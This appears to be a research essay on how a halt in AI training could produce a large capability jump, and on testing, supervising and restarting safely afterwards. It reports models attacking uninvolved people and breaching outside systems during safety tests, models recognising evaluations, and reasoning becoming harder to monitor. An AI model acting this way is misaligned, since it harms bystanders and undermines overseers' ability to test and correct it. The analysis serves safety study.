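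Evaluators would also lack tests of the right difficulty. If a model passes every task in a test, evaluators learn only that its ability exceeds the test's level. By the earlier conversion, a 729-fold jump would raise time horizons from 27 hours to between 540 and 1,600 hours. Timing two people on each of fifty tasks of that length, as in METR's cost example, would take 54,000 to 160,000 hours of skilled work, or 27 to 80 years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators are already struggling even without such a jump. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and expensive compute are straining them as capabilities become harder to measure.

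The quickest tests would probably be the first to lose their value. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some of the company's automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. To establish that, OpenAI also uses slower evidence, such as experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour and expensive evaluations by outside organisations. A model far beyond the old frontier might score highly on every quick test, leaving evaluators to do the slow work in every area of risk.

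The third loss is early warning. A dangerous behaviour often shows up first in a model too weak to do much damage with it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found similar problems in models from other developers, so the incident was a warning to the whole industry. If developers skip several generations, the first such incident might involve a far more capable model.

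A model might also breach outside systems while it is being tested. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Evaluators would have to build secure test environments for the first model after a halt without knowing what it could do.

### Testing intervals, then and now

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for identifying and handling severe risks. Several early frameworks based the timing of tests on effective compute. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

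Anthropic's original policy set a fourfold interval between tests and required a sixfold safety buffer. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 on the grounds that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be. The company kept the fourfold interval at that point, but lengthened the interval for improvements made after pretraining from three months to six, because testing every three months had left its staff too little time to run thorough tests and develop better methods.

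Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has no compute interval. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks than those earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

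Google requires an assessment of critical capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous levels so that staff should know if a model might reach one of those levels before the next assessment. Google may test more often if models are improving too quickly for this safety margin, but it has not committed to a particular interval.

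OpenAI tests models before deployment and treats a single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more. It has also begun to attach conditions to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. These guidelines are early, and OpenAI is still developing a framework to turn them into rules.

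Scheduling evaluations by calendar or release date works tolerably well when a fourfold gain takes seven months, but poorly after a restart. In the example, the new model is 120 times beyond the old frontier after 30 days, when it is still in pretraining and has not been deployed even internally. Developers may well test it voluntarily, but none of these published rules sets a fixed date for a full capability assessment that early.

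A rule based on the speed of progress would also be ambiguous. Anthropic treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause, as one sign that a model can dramatically accelerate AI research. In its illustration, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. In the worked example, S also grows 9-fold a year, for three years. Measured from the start of the halt, progress never exceeds that normal rate, but measured from resumption, it is 729-fold in six months. Anthropic would have to choose a starting date before it could apply the threshold, which helps determine when outside reviewers must examine a risk report.

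### The schedule of fourfold steps

Suppose evaluators went back to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Each day of the run adds about four times the old frontier model's effective compute, so the tests would be close together early in the run and then spread out.

| Multiple of the old frontier | Day of the run | Time until the model is another 10% further on | Multiple after a 25-day assessment |
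|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 hours | 104 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 hours | 116 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.6 days | 164 |
| 256 | 64 | 6.4 days | 356 |

The 25 days come from a recent case. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Those weeks included more than testing, so the dates give only a rough idea of how long a careful answer takes.

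If evaluators began an assessment of that length at the first step and training continued, then by the time they finished, the model would be 26 times beyond the version they had tested. They would have to finish in under two and a half hours to report before the model had advanced by a tenth. At the fourth step, they would have almost a week. Staff would therefore have to automate the early tests and prepare them before the run began.

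The schedule depends heavily on S. If S were 18, the first step would come after about 40 days and the second after about 160, which is not much faster than evaluators are used to. If S were 47,000, all four steps would fall within the first day.

A checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is also hard to test properly. A developer has to finish and post-train a copy to find out what it can do as an agent, which may take days or weeks. Quick tests of a raw checkpoint would measure prediction loss and answers to short questions, and would probably understate what a finished version could do. Developers can pause the run while evaluators catch up, but expensive chips would then sit idle or have to be used for something else.

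Evaluators would also need to know S to follow the schedule, and they might not. If a developer believed that S was 100, it would plan the first fourfold test for the end of the first week. If S were actually 729, the model would by then be 29 times beyond the old frontier. It would be safer to trigger tests with something staff can measure during the run, such as the prediction loss that Pachocki proposed for shared limits. A loss trigger would work even if the developer guessed S wrong, though it would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

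### Predicting the large model from small ones

Developers could also train smaller models with the new algorithms before the full run and extrapolate from their results. This works well for pretraining loss. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

After a halt, even small models trained with the new algorithms could be very capable. With S at 729, a run using 1/182 of the full run's physical compute would produce a model at four times the old frontier. A developer could train one finished model at each of 1, 4, 16 and 64 times the old frontier for about 12% of the full run's compute, or about three weeks on the same chips. Evaluators would then have some of the intermediate models that the halt had skipped, and could test them as working agents instead of half-trained checkpoints.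 I know of no better use for that compute, but compute can't give these models the months of public use that a normal predecessor has had.

These forecasts are less reliable when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the stored algorithms include one like the transformer, whose advantage grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in run size. A model trained with a 182nd of the full run's compute would get only about a seventh of the full-size model's benefit. It would be at about half the old frontier's level instead of four times beyond it. A developer that trained models of several sizes could measure how quickly the advantage was growing and correct the forecast, but the corrected forecast would still depend on the trend continuing at untested sizes.

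Particular abilities are hard to predict even from a perfect forecast of loss. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from 0.6% to 37%, so a modest, predictable improvement at each step can look like a sudden new ability. Evaluators can reduce the surprise by measuring the steps separately, if they know which steps matter.

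Behaviour is harder to predict than ability, because it depends on what a developer rewards during training and on the situations in which people use the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The announcement contains no figures on how well small runs predict behaviour in large ones. In its later guidelines on safety documentation, OpenAI says that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, partly because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

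### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are most useful when a model behaves the same way in them as elsewhere. Current models often recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

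That figure counts how often the possibility came up, but a model might consider it and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

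Models can also be wrong about being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. In other cases it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

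Test recognition therefore undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. For an ordinary new model, evaluators can partly compensate by comparing its behaviour in tests with its predecessor's behaviour in months of real use. The first model after a halt would have no close predecessor in use, so its developer would have to rely more on test results at a time when good results were less informative.

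### Supervising a much stronger model

Developers increasingly use AI models to supervise other AI models, both to judge their answers during training and to monitor what they do afterwards. Two studies measured how well this supervision works when the supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and the performance GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. It closed much less of the gap when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. On chess puzzles, training on answers from the weakest models closed almost none of the gap, and training on answers from models closer in ability to the one being trained closed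 more. These experiments involved honest mistakes, so they may overstate how well the method would work on a model that behaves badly on purpose.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play games in which one player oversees another. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the success rate ranged from 52% in a debating game to 9% in a war game. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score ten points out of eleven. The success rates were lower for larger gaps. The games are simple stand-ins for real supervision, so the trend matters more than the percentages.

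A halt could create an unusually wide gap between a new model and the model supervising it. After a ban on all training, the best available supervisor would be the old frontier model, 729 times behind the finished new one. If the halt allowed runs a hundredth the size of the old frontier run, a model trained within that limit would be only 100 times behind. Under *GATE*'s tradeoff between inference and training, a supervisor 729 times behind would need between 700 and 500,000 times as much inference to make up the difference, and longer thinking would probably stop helping long before that. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring already uses about 20% as much inference compute as the activity it covers.

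Each of the models skipped during the halt could have helped to supervise the next. The four intermediate models described above could provide some of that supervision, if evaluators had time to establish that each one was trustworthy before relying on it.

Supervisors also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale up. A capability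 jump would bring several years' worth of reductions in loss in a single model.

Models are already becoming harder to monitor, even without a jump in capability. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in May 2026 and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

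### What developers and evaluators could prepare during a halt

A halt also gives people time to prepare. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, even if AI systems do most of the work. On this view, researchers could use the same three years that produce the jump to develop better ways of handling it. Carlsmith also lists overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire, since society would not have adapted to the progress that had built up.

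How much the time is worth depends on which preparations require access to the stronger model.

Evaluators could do most of the work on harder tests during the halt. Timing people on very long tasks would take 54,000 to 160,000 hours, which would be impossible to fit into the first weeks of a training run but would occupy only 9 to 27 people full-time over a three-year halt. A single 1,600-hour task takes one person about 40 weeks, longer than the whole training run in the example, so evaluators would have to start before training resumed. They could also use three years of records from the old model to make the tests more like real work. However, they could not check whether a stronger model would recognise those tests, or find every flaw in tasks that no existing model could complete.

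Secure test environments, logging and incident response plans need even less access, but they may take weeks or longer to set up. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, many of OpenAI's workloads involving Astra were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, carries over only partly from one model to another. Researchers could spend the halt improving their methods on the old frontier model, but a new design might work differently inside. They could test the methods on small models built with the new algorithms only if the law allowed small training runs. Either way, once the new model existed, developers would have to recalibrate any detector that reads internal activity.

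Whether stronger supervisors are available depends most on the type of halt, because a ceiling would let developers train new ones and a complete ban would not. Under either rule, researchers could study supervision across large capability gaps by having weak models supervise the old frontier model, as Burns and colleagues did with GPT-4. They would learn how quickly supervision fails as the gap widens, though applying the result to a stronger model would again mean extrapolating.

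Research agents might help less with evaluation than with algorithm research, because designing a good safety test takes the kind of judgement they lacked in METR's tests. If agents doubled the pace of algorithm research but barely sped up test design, a longer halt would give evaluators more time but also a larger jump to prepare for. Governments and developers could offset this by assigning more people and compute to evaluation, and the halt would free some of both.

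## Restarting in steps, and whether the jump is a reason not to halt

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a halt because the first model trained after it could gain several years of progress at once. If that jump is dangerous enough, a halt could leave everyone worse off than no halt.

### The argument that halts backfire

The argument became prominent in 2023, after an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. The blogger Scott Alexander's summary of a debate about pausing AI, *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), gives the simplest version, which rests on the hardware overhang described earlier. Alexander thought a pause might also slow algorithm research very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on. Research agents strengthen the argument because they might speed up algorithm research during a pause.

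Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that if only some countries paused, the others would start to catch up. Political pressure to end the pause would then grow, making it hard for governments to lift it gradually. Belrose also expected safety research to stagnate without more advanced models to study. She put the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40%, and considered this a greater danger than faster progress afterwards.

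A critic commenting on her post agreed that stopping and then removing all limits would make very fast progress more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. The critic wanted a moratorium that led to lasting regulation, under which developers could build only the powerful systems they could show to be safe. This is a good defence of the plan, but governments cannot always end a policy as planned. Matthew Barnett warned in the same debate that an indefinite pause might collapse and release the whole overhang.

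In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the related argument that developers should race ahead to keep any overhang small. They argue that racing would not guarantee gradual change, because intelligence may have thresholds, as the rapid rise of humans suggests. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might also soon discover how to run a thousand faster copies of itself. They add that racing creates its own overhang, because the chips that trained a model become free to run it when training ends. Above all, they say, people do not learn how to make AI safe by building stronger AI sooner.

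Their reply shows that sudden jumps can happen even without a halt, but it covers stored hardware, not how to release stored algorithms safely. Supporters of slowing AI now mostly accept overhang as a downside. Larsen and colleagues argue that it makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. They add that the overhang may never be released suddenly if the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

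### Danger while waiting and danger while climbing

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides a way to put numbers on this trade-off. Gan, an economist, separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of each step up to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. With c for capability, v for the speed at which it rises and Z for accumulated safety knowledge, the chance per month of losing control of AI for good is

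hazard = [h(c) + k(c) · v] · e^(−Z)

Climbing more slowly means spending more months at each level, so total state hazard rises. Total step hazard stays the same, because the climb includes the same steps at any speed. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole climb, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. That chance corresponds to an H of 1.386, which Gan divides equally between the two kinds of hazard.

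Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start and learn nothing from safety research. Waiting adds only 0.028 to H, because the first model is not very dangerous. The available compute quadruples during the pause, which doubles the speed of research when it resumes. The climb then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the world spends less time with each dangerous model, which lowers H by 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

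Pausing later reduces the risk after the pause by about as much as pausing earlier, but the pause itself is more dangerous because a stronger model is already in use. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and starting any later raises the overall risk.

This counts against what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", which would come just before AI becomes dangerous so that safety researchers have the best possible models to study. In Gan's model, which also accounts for that advantage, the best time for a 12-month pause devoted to safety research is month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive during the climb and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by the end.

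The gain from a pause in which no one learns anything depends on the assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. Under that assumption, developers who climb twice as fast face twice the monthly hazard for half as long, so the total hazard from the steps is the same. The worry about overhang is that hurrying makes each step more dangerous, for instance because evaluators miss problems they would have caught with more time. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could then add risk. The last column below shows the results of Gan's equations if monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed.

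| Effect of a 12-month pause at the start | Danger proportional to speed | Danger grows with speed squared |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | +0.028 | +0.028 |
| Less time at each level | −0.201 | −0.201 |
| More dangerous steps | 0 | +0.287 |
| Change in cumulative hazard | −0.173 | +0.114 |
| Chance of catastrophe (75% with no pause) | 70% | 78% |

The pause makes no difference if step hazard grows with speed to the power of about 1.6. Nobody has measured this power.

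Gan's model includes growing compute but not stored algorithms, and stored algorithms could make the climb after a pause much faster. In the main worked example, S reaches 729 after a three-year halt, and a half-year training run then delivers almost three years of normal progress, about six times the usual speed. If the whole climb in Gan's scenario went six times as fast after the pause, the chance of catastrophe would be about 57% if danger is proportional to speed, and almost 99% if it is proportional to the square of speed. With a large store of algorithms, the model can therefore be used to support either side of the debate.

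All these figures assume that people learn nothing during the pause. In the same scenario, if developers moved their capability research compute to safety research during a 12-month pause and then resumed at the old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 15%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a guess by the AI Futures Project, so the 15% depends on that guess. Still, it suggests that what people learn could matter far more than a moderate change in speed.

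A developer can also avoid the jump by resuming at the old pace, which Gan calls a "replay". Because compute quadruples during the year, the developer can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest to serve customers or study safety. With stored algorithms, it would need an even smaller share, and someone would have to stop it from using more.

### Keeping the store of algorithms small

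Governments could shrink the jump by restricting algorithm research. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines this with limits on compute (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

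Even a partly effective ban on research could help a good deal. If it halved the pace of progress throughout a three-year halt, S would reach 27 instead of 729 in the main example.

The weak point is enforcement against AI agents. Inspectors who check whether chips are training or running models could not tell agents doing algorithm research from ordinary inference unless they also looked at the content of the work. Scher and colleagues meant their halt to begin before anyone built systems that could automate AI research, but it may already be too late to start one by then.

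Restricting research could also enlarge the other overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that people can shrink one overhang only by enlarging others. If chips accumulate while software doesn't improve, developers can run more AI researchers when the restrictions end. A ban on algorithm research therefore works best alongside limits on the supply of chips.

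Secrecy is another way to slow research. In the discussion after AI Futures Project announced its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, one participant proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another objected that both governments would then know any extremely efficient algorithm the researchers found, and either could secretly use it.

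As algorithms improve, governments could instead lower the compute ceiling. But that leaves all of S to arrive when the halt ends, as explained earlier, and a lower ceiling is harder to enforce. If algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year, a run of 10²² FLOP would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the start after about two years. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Using *GATE*'s figure for an H100 and an S of 729, those 16 chips could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP of training in a year, over three times the old frontier run in the example. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

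### Restricting research compute, research agents or training loss

A cap on the share of compute used for capability research would slow both algorithm research and training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, to stop them from passing off capability research as safety work. Larsen and Dean propose a 15% cap, with companies logging every job on their chips and independent auditors verifying the totals.

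When a government lifts such a cap, companies can quickly move compute back. Returning from 15% to the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example would multiply the compute for capability research by about 4.3, and returning from 5% would multiply it by about 13. Both factors are much smaller than 729, though any algorithms stored under the cap would make the jump larger.

Companies could also get around the cap by having customers generate training data for them. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It acknowledges that most of the slowdown from a constant cap comes while models are fairly weak, although time is more valuable later. In Gan's scenario, a similar rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if people learn nothing from safety research, because they spend longer at every level of danger.

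The AI Futures Project also proposes delaying companies' use of new models for AI research, for instance by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. By the end of a three-year ban on training, every existing model would meet this condition, so the rule would not reduce the jump. Afterwards, however, the first new model could not help to design its successors for nine months, which would weaken the feedback loop when it was most dangerous. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, but the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

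Gan's results are less favourable for a lag than for the other rules. A lag slows progress most when the frontier has recently moved fastest, so it adds time late in the rise in capability, when each month is most dangerous. If safety research produces no knowledge, a 21-month lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. But a lag can reduce the risk substantially if safety research becomes more productive as models improve.

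A limit on training loss, like a loss trigger for tests, would not depend on an estimate of S. Pachocki proposes that developers not cross a first limit until they have met a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning, with further limits after that. He expects transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's measure of loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. By the same rough conversion as before, going from 0.76, the lowest figure given earlier, to 0.70 would take about 2.3 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, 4 times if it is 0.3 and 15 times if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the floor, so regulators could not tell in advance how large a step they were allowing.

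Developers' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them appear closer to a limit than they were. Measuring loss per character would largely solve this. Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in the test, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

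A limit on loss also doesn't restrict post-training, which Larsen and colleagues think developers could plausibly use to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Unless the rules also restrict algorithm research, developers would keep accumulating discoveries while they waited at each limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a starting point that others could improve.

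### Raising the limit fourfold at a time

If a store of algorithms has already built up, governments can release it gradually. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and companies in several countries slowly scale up together until they build superintelligence in 2040. Publishing all research prevents any one company from keeping a private store of algorithms and gives companies less reason to look for new ones.

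Plan A relies on increasing compute while holding algorithms back, so unused chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could cause very fast progress if the deal broke down. As a deterrent, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips. One participant in the discussion of the plan preferred to limit the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve slowly. Fewer unused chips would then be available if the deal broke down, but algorithms would be more advanced.

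In the example of a three-year ban on training, a shorter staged restart could cover the 729-fold jump in five steps, with four fourfold increases (256-fold in total) and a last increase of 2.8-fold. The first legal limit would be low enough that the new algorithms would yield only a fourfold gain.

| Step | Legal limit (FLOP) | New model, as a multiple of the old frontier | Further gain from going straight to full size |
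|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 4 | 182 times |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 16 | 46 times |
| 3 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 11 times |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 256 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 10²⁶ | 729 | None |

On the chips that trained the old model in half a year, the first four runs would take about 1, 4, 16 and 64 days. If evaluators took 25 days to assess each of these models before the next run began, as in OpenAI's recent case, the four extra steps would add about six months. In return, people would have a finished model to test at each level.

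The agents would keep doing algorithm research during those six months. If S kept growing ninefold a year, it would triple by the start of the last run, so each step after the first would be about fivefold and the final model would be about 2,200 times beyond the old frontier. Governments could keep the steps to fourfold by raising the limit more slowly. But if each step lasted longer than about seven and a half months, better algorithms alone would supply the fourfold gain, and governments could never raise the legal limit. A long, careful restart therefore requires some control over algorithm research too.

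Scale-dependent improvements would also make each step larger. If the stored algorithms included one like the transformer, each fourfold increase in run size would multiply effective compute by nearly seven. Regulators could check for this by starting with a run they expected only to match the old model. If the new model did better, or if the gains grew from step to step, they could make the next increase smaller.

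If φ is −0.5 and S has reached only 18, just over two fourfold steps cover the whole jump, and better algorithms enlarge each step much less. Governments could then take several months over each step, as long as the amount of hardware did not also jump.

Rivalry would push governments to go faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. A three-year halt by the United States alone would use up that lead long before the restart, and its government would then have a strong reason to skip the steps, much as Belrose predicted. A safety rule could also conflict with a deadline set by a rival. In Gan's scenario, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep monthly danger below a fixed limit and delay progress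 by at most a year.

If rivals halted together, the main danger would be cheating. The last column of the table shows how much a developer could gain by ignoring the current limit. At the first step, a full-size run would finish 182 times beyond the best legal model and would pass it in about a day. By the fourth step, the gain would be only a factor of 2.8. The schedule is therefore most vulnerable to cheating at the start, before the parties have practiced restarting together.

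Governments could also make early cheating much harder by releasing chips for training in stages. At *GATE*'s figure for an H100, about 220 chips could complete the first legal run in a month but would need 15 years for a full-size run. To complete a full-size run in half a year, a developer would have to divert about 6,700 chips from serving customers, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. They could easily miss a much smaller group of chips on which agents were still looking for better algorithms.
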